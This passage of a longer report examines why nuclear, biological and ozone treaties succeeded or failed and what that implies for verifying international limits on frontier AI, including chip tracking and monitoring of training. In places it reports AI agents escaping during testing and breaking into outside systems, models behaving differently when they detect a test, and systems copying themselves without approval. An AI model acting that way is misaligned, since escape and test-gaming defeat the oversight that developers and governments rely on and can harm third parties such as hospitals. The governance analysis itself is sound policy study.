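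The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how enforcement can fail on both sides. Iran agreed to strict limits on uranium enrichment and to extra inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Having lost much of the relief, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and cut back the extra inspections in 2021.

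On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. At the end of 2025 it was still a member of the NPT, but inspectors could not say where that uranium was.

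The penalties here were severe but poorly targeted. Iran was bombed while it was still in the treaty and admitting some inspectors, whereas North Korea left, built weapons and was not attacked. Another government might conclude that it should leave early and build weapons quickly. The attacks may have set back Iran's nuclear programme, but they also left the IAEA much less able to monitor it.

#### Did the treaty stop anyone?

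Most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how many would have tried without the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Countries choose whether to join the NPT, so comparing members with non-members can again mislead. Suppose 80 countries don't want a bomb and 20 do, and the treaty is joined by all 80 and by 5 of the 20. Even if the treaty changes nobody's plans, only 5 of its 85 members (6%) will seek a bomb, compared with all 15 outsiders. The NPT probably looks more effective than it is because it attracted the more peaceful countries. The bias runs the other way for Responsible Care, which attracted the dirtier chemical firms.

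The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this effect by comparing countries that seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. CSIS considers this the best statistical evidence available, but warns that countries hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so researchers can't be sure the countries they compared were truly similar. However, only a large unmeasured difference would reverse the result.

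American power also supported the NPT. American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less need for a bomb, and American pressure ended secret work on nuclear weapons in South Korea and Taiwan. For most members the treaty is self-enforcing in Barrett's sense, because a country gains more from going without nuclear weapons if its neighbours do too, and inspections reassure each country about the others. It isn't self-enforcing for a government that thinks only a bomb will keep it in power.

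### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China can each veto action.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, ratified it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In about 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research on drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

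In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Researchers who then visited Sverdlovsk found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

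The admission therefore came twenty years after the ban, even though thousands of people knew the secret and one accident had killed dozens. As for the deterrence condition, the Soviet government faced a low chance of detection and almost no penalty, because it could veto any Security Council action. It may also have believed that the Americans were cheating.

The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, three years before the treaty. President Nixon saw little military use for biological weapons when the country already had nuclear ones, and he had good reason not to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative. American compliance is therefore weak evidence that the treaty restrained anybody. Countries that didn't want biological weapons kept to the treaty, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them most.

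Members negotiated for years over an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. The first objection was serious, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial. But even imperfect inspections would have made it harder to hide a program as large as Biopreparat. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues that the convention already offers a legal basis for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but predicts that countries will struggle to agree on new obligations.

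The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, so one that builds them has to hide the work from its own citizens and scientists, any of whom might expose it. Pasechnik exposed the Soviet program, though an inspector might have done so years earlier.

### Which case does AI resemble?

Frontier AI shares features with all three technologies.

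| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A few large chemical firms, plus small illegal ones | Countries with enrichment or plutonium plants | Many well-equipped laboratories | Perhaps a dozen developers, using chips from very few makers |
| Peaceful use | Cooling and foam, with good substitutes | Electricity and medicine | Vaccines and research | Most of what the models do |
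| What reveals a breach | Gas in the air | Missing material, uranium particles, large buildings | Often only an accident or an informer | Large data centres, but not what their chips are calculating |
| Ease of copying | Each tonne needs raw materials | Each kilogram needs raw materials | Microbes multiply | Anyone with the weights can copy them |

The supply of chips looks most like the CFC market. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines TSMC needs. Countries that control this supply could hurt an outsider by cutting off its access to chips. But AI has no equivalent of the substitute that made DuPont willing to give up CFCs. A developer can sell a safer model, but if safety means stopping at a certain level of ability, the developer has nothing to sell in place of the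 model it gave up.

Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it needs a large industrial site. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take 100 days on about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With cooling, the site would use around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images can reveal a building like that, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving millions of customers, and computing leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb can't fall nearly as much.

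Once a model exists, it is more like a microbe, because a thief can carry its weights on a few hard drives and nobody can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy. The same model can help a company defend its network or help a criminal attack one, just as the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. An agreement would therefore be easier to check before and during training than afterwards.

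An agreement on AI has the advantage that it could start with two governments instead of more than a hundred, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. In Barrett's terms, each government would know that its own cheating was likely to end the agreement, which would deter it from cheating if the other could detect this in time.

Cheating on an AI treaty could bring a greater reward than cheating on the ozone treaty. An illegal CFC factory made some money but did not change the balance of power, so a five-year delay in detecting it was tolerable. North Korea's rulers gained a more lasting benefit, because other countries became much more reluctant to attack them once they had a bomb. If a government believed that a secret lead in AI would protect it from punishment in the same way, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it. Its rivals would have to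 detect the cheating within months, before the lead became too large to reverse.

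## Attempts to coordinate AI safety between countries

Outside the European Union, no government has agreed to limit frontier AI in return for a rival doing the same, or to let foreign inspectors check its developers. Governments have signed declarations at four summits and created a scientific panel at the United Nations, and the United States and China have promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents. Most plans for limits and inspections come from researchers and campaigners, and neither the United States nor China has adopted one.

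### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and other countries have since hosted three more.

| Summit | Who signed | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperate on research and meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, without China | Propose shared risk thresholds before the next summit |
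| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Cooperate voluntarily, mostly on access to AI and its uses |

None of these declarations is legally binding or requires a government to test or restrict a model. But at Bletchley, the American and Chinese governments both acknowledged in writing that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test models, and the attending governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI risk.

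The ministers in Seoul came closest to a specific rule when they planned to propose, in time for the Paris summit, thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. But France gave the summit a broader theme, and the final statement contained no thresholds. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement did too little on national security and global governance.

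The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the focus of the declarations shifted from catastrophic risk towards access and economic benefits. Barrett describes the same trade-off in environmental treaties, where negotiators attract more members by asking less of them. Even then, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

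Only one AI treaty binds the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It puts little pressure on frontier developers because countries can choose how to apply it to private companies, national security is exempt, and it imposes no fines.

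The safety institutes do more practical work. Britain's AI Security Institute deepened its partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June. Shared tests help countries that can't afford to develop their own, but they don't give an institute the power to demand access to a model.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent panel of 40 experts to assess the science of AI, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. The United States objected, and in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as Johnson recounts in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

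The first dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and covered much more than catastrophes. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for child safety tests, human decisions in courts and hospitals, renewable power for data centres, and help for developing countries. These are sensible subjects for an organisation with 193 members, most of which have no frontier AI developer. But a two-day meeting with such a long agenda is unlikely to settle a testing standard, and developers will probably have replaced their best models by the next meeting in May 2027.

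On 21 September, the leaders of about 20 countries called for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and a system for sharing incident reports. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), after the summer's break-ins. The leaders also asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold. The appeal creates no agency and names no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

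The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign. The signatories were therefore mostly asking for control over other countries' companies. They have some leverage. The Netherlands signed, and it could restrict exports of the ASML machines that the most advanced chips depend on. The president of the European Commission also signed, and the Commission can order a model off the EU market. But either step could bring American retaliation, and neither the Netherlands nor the Commission has threatened to take one for this purpose.

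### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover nearly all the leading developers. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

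Such a channel could help if, for example, an American company's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the American state. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and Hugging Face detected the July intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. No US federal law requires developers to report such incidents, so the channel also depends on state laws and the companies' goodwill.

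Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the September summit, told CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had also agreed, when they met in China, to keep humans involved whenever armed forces use AI to make decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and both governments included it in their written accounts. Bessent's version covers far more, but nobody can hold a government to unpublished wording. "Involved" might mean that an officer weighs the evidence, or that he approves a list of targets in a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

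Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and calls the technology "almost completely good", although he also said at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". His position is compatible with a hotline but not with foreign inspectors in American data centres.

China is more open to global governance in principle, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But it wants faster adoption rather than a slowdown. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese officials also have some reason to suspect the motives behind any proposal to freeze AI at current capabilities, since a freeze would preserve the American lead and the United States has spent years restricting China's access to chips.

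At home, China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. An outsider could check compliance with this standard more easily than with most Western safety frameworks. However, much of the testing concerns political and other content that the government bans, so the officials who can hold back an AI product have experience mostly in censorship. The 2023 rules also exempt models that aren't offered to the public, so they wouldn't have covered escapes during testing like those of 2026.

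### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring both powers into one agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

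- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail is the most useful, because it could raise the chance that an outsider detects a breach. The fourth is too broad for anyone to check. Burnham has not proposed a penalty for breaking any of them. G20 agreements are political statements that need every member's consent, so Trump or Xi could remove anything he disliked. The G20 includes most of the countries that matter, with the Netherlands represented through the EU, but Taiwan, the home of TSMC, belongs to neither the G20 nor the UN.

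Burnham relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They warned that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

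Inc. Russia's news summary of the letter (2026) gives some of the evidence. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day. Much of this data comes from the developers' own estimates. The directors called their conclusion highly uncertain and acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. Even so, the timetable looks slow given this trend, since the G20 leaders aren't due to meet in Britain until November 2027. Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long. The institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, but they will be voluntary.

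Burnham would have a stronger case abroad if Britain had passed a frontier AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) criticised the government for still not introducing a bill. A year later, Burnham announced a new cabinet committee and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill, but he only asked frontier developers to be transparent and offered them his institute's help.

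The institute therefore depends on developers' consent. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. Both accounts may be accurate, because each developer decides which models to share under a voluntary arrangement. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that controlling AI will be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. It will be awkward for Britain to ask other governments for independent checks that its own law doesn't guarantee.

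### Red lines and certificates

Campaigners have proposed starting with a short list of things that AI must never do. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement. The call doesn't specify the lines, but its organisers offered examples such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves without human approval.

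Governments might accept a few prohibitions, such as a ban on software that copies itself, more easily than a general limit on AI, because nobody openly argues for such software. But the ban on biological weapons also had near-universal support in principle, and it failed because it lacked inspections. A ban on certain AI behaviour is even harder to check, because inspectors have to predict what a model would do, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. By early December there was no sign of an agreement.

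Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more developed system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries instead of companies:

1. A new international organisation sets minimum standards for how governments regulate civilian AI.
2. It examines each country's laws and how well the country enforces them, and certifies those that pass.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones.
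4. They also refuse to export specialised AI chips and similar inputs to uncertified countries.

Aviation already has a similar system. A UN agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States doesn't let airlines add flights to American airports if their home countries fall short of its standards. Such an AI body could stay fairly small because national regulators would still inspect the developers. The trade penalties would give governments the incentive to join that Barrett's model requires, provided enough large economies joined first.

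The chip ban looks workable because customs officers can recognise a chip. The import ban would be much harder to enforce, because an engineer in an uncertified country might use an uncertified model to design a car that contains no AI. The ozone treaty's members dropped a similar ban for this reason. The penalties would also work best against small countries. If the United States stayed outside, members would have to give up American software and chips to punish it, and would probably suffer more than it did. The organisation would then be under pressure to certify a powerful country that didn't qualify.

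### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

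- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Members would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the inspections.
- The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against violators, and could go on to disrupt their projects.

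The training limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's main threshold. Developers passed it some time ago. Training the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models and narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

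The research ban is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues justify it by citing an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with 1.2 × 10²² operations after four years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴). A few months later it would need fewer than 10²², and nobody would be monitoring the run. A limit on computing power alone would therefore soon stop working.

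The proposal has obvious drawbacks, and its drafters list several. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak commercial secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. The drafters accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Supporters and critics disagree more about this danger than about the treaty itself. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer a lighter agreement, since a halt lasting decades would delay medical advances that might save many lives.

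### What inspectors could count

An AI treaty would rely on physical things that inspectors can find. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that new chips are the easiest to find because, by his estimate, about three factories in the world make the key component of nearly all AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre.

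Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Governments would have to combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data and tips from employees. Nuclear inspectors do similar bookkeeping with uranium, and a small error could matter here too. If the world had 10 million H100 chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could train three models at once with 10²⁶ operations each, at the previous section's rate of 29,000 chips for 100 days per model.

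Large data centres are easy to spot, but enforcing a strict limit on training compute would also require finding smaller sites. At the same rate per chip as before, a training run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days. The chips would cost around $9 million. They would need about 0.4 megawatts, which a medium-sized office building could supply, so no satellite would pick out the site.

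A government that cheated on this scale would gain little at first, because its model would be weaker than those already available. A secret project that could overtake the frontier would need tens of thousands of chips and would be much easier to find. The danger from small sites would grow as methods improved, which is another reason for the proposed research ban. Scher admits that verifying the ban is one of the weak points of the plan. Verification would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers among the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

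#### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors also have to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. Scher describes three methods, none of which is ready.

An AI chip could record its own work and send a signed report. But the government that owns the chip may want to cheat, and current chips aren't secure against an owner with a state's resources.

Inspectors could make large-scale training very inefficient by dividing a data centre into small groups of chips and restricting the traffic between them. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates, but chips that answer customers' questions need to share much less. The restriction would stop working if developers learned to train with less communication.

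Inspectors can check an operator's records of what its chips did by rerunning random samples of the work on their own machines and comparing the results. If 5% of the recorded work is false and inspectors check 60 random pieces, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The method is efficient, but it can't detect chips that the operator never declared. Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme for the same reason.

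#### The problem with counting training

Even perfect monitoring of training would miss some of what makes a model dangerous. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or use better software tools. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, exactly the limit in the MIRI treaty, if the developer uses more computing power each time it runs the model. Laws that count only training operations miss these gains in capability.

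Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use, such as checking which model a provider is really running. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial products. They are weakest against states, the users a treaty is meant to restrain, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The precise scores deserve some caution because one person made the ratings, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

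The MIRI treaty, drafted in 2025, would let people keep using existing models because it assumes that none was yet catastrophically dangerous. It acknowledges that if developers had already trained such a model, governments would need more invasive controls on its use. The 2026 break-ins make leaving use uncontrolled look riskier than it did in 2025, though they don't show that today's models could cause a catastrophe.

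### Can unreliable governments make a reliable treaty?

Anyone who distrusts governments has good reason to distrust an international organisation made up of them. The American government has weakened its own AI rules and approved chip sales that its rivals wanted. China uses its AI rules to control speech. Britain has delayed a law that its governing party promised. An international organisation would depend on these governments for money, staff and enforcement. Its most powerful members could also block action against themselves, as the Soviet Union could in the UN Security Council.

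But governments have different biases, and these can offset one another. An American official may be reluctant to hurt OpenAI, but a Chinese inspector would not be. European privacy law provides some evidence that this works, since other countries' regulators pushed Ireland into much larger fines than it had proposed. Rival governments have the independence that the FAA lacked at Boeing. They also have reasons to steal secrets and exaggerate violations, so both sides would need to see the evidence. The EU case was also easier, because its members share courts and had already accepted binding decisions.

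A stronger reply, from the first section, is that an agreement changes what each government gains by being careful. The same numbers can also be used to calculate how quickly inspectors would have to detect cheating. Suppose two governments each get 3 points a year while both restrain their developers. If one secretly cheats, it gets 4 points a year until the other notices, and then both race and get 1 point a year each.

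Over ten years, an honest government gets 30 points. One that cheats from the start gets 4 + 9 = 13 if it is caught after one year, and 24 + 4 = 28 if it is caught after six. Even slow inspections are therefore enough to make honesty the better choice, without a world police force or governments of good character.

This changes if a secret project could produce a lead that nobody can reverse. Suppose such a lead is worth 100 points, and a country that cheats wins it unless inspectors discover the project within the first year. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of escaping detection that year is above about 20%, because 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 100 = 30.4. Inspectors would have to catch more than 80% of such projects within a year, far more than nuclear inspectors managed in Iraq.

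Governments' beliefs about the danger may matter even more than the inspections. Scher points out that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 points, but thinks success has a 10% chance of destroying everything, which it values at −1,000 points. The project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 points, so the government shouldn't want it even if it could never be caught. If the government sees AI mainly as a race to win, it will see the same treaty as a trap. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" suggests that his view, at least, has not changed much.

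An agreement would also have to survive elections. A formal treaty needs 67 votes in the U.S. Senate, so even if every Democrat in the new Congress supported it, it would need 11 Republicans. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but a successor could leave it, as Trump left the Iran deal. China would therefore have good reason to ask for limits that the United States couldn't quickly reverse, such as keeping chips in monitored sites.

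Mutual limits do less to counter lobbying. They would make it harder for companies to defend weak rules by arguing that a rival will get ahead. But a government that is lenient because developers fund its politicians or because it wants the tax revenue will be tempted to agree on weak limits with a rival that has the same incentives. The United States and China, for example, could fully comply with such an agreement without making anyone much safer.

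The United States and China would also have to deal with developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone in a third country did. Controlling the chip supply could lengthen the second period. Open-weight models would shorten it, because a developer elsewhere could start from a published Chinese or American model instead of training one from scratch. The two governments could agree to stop companies from publishing more capable models, but they couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.
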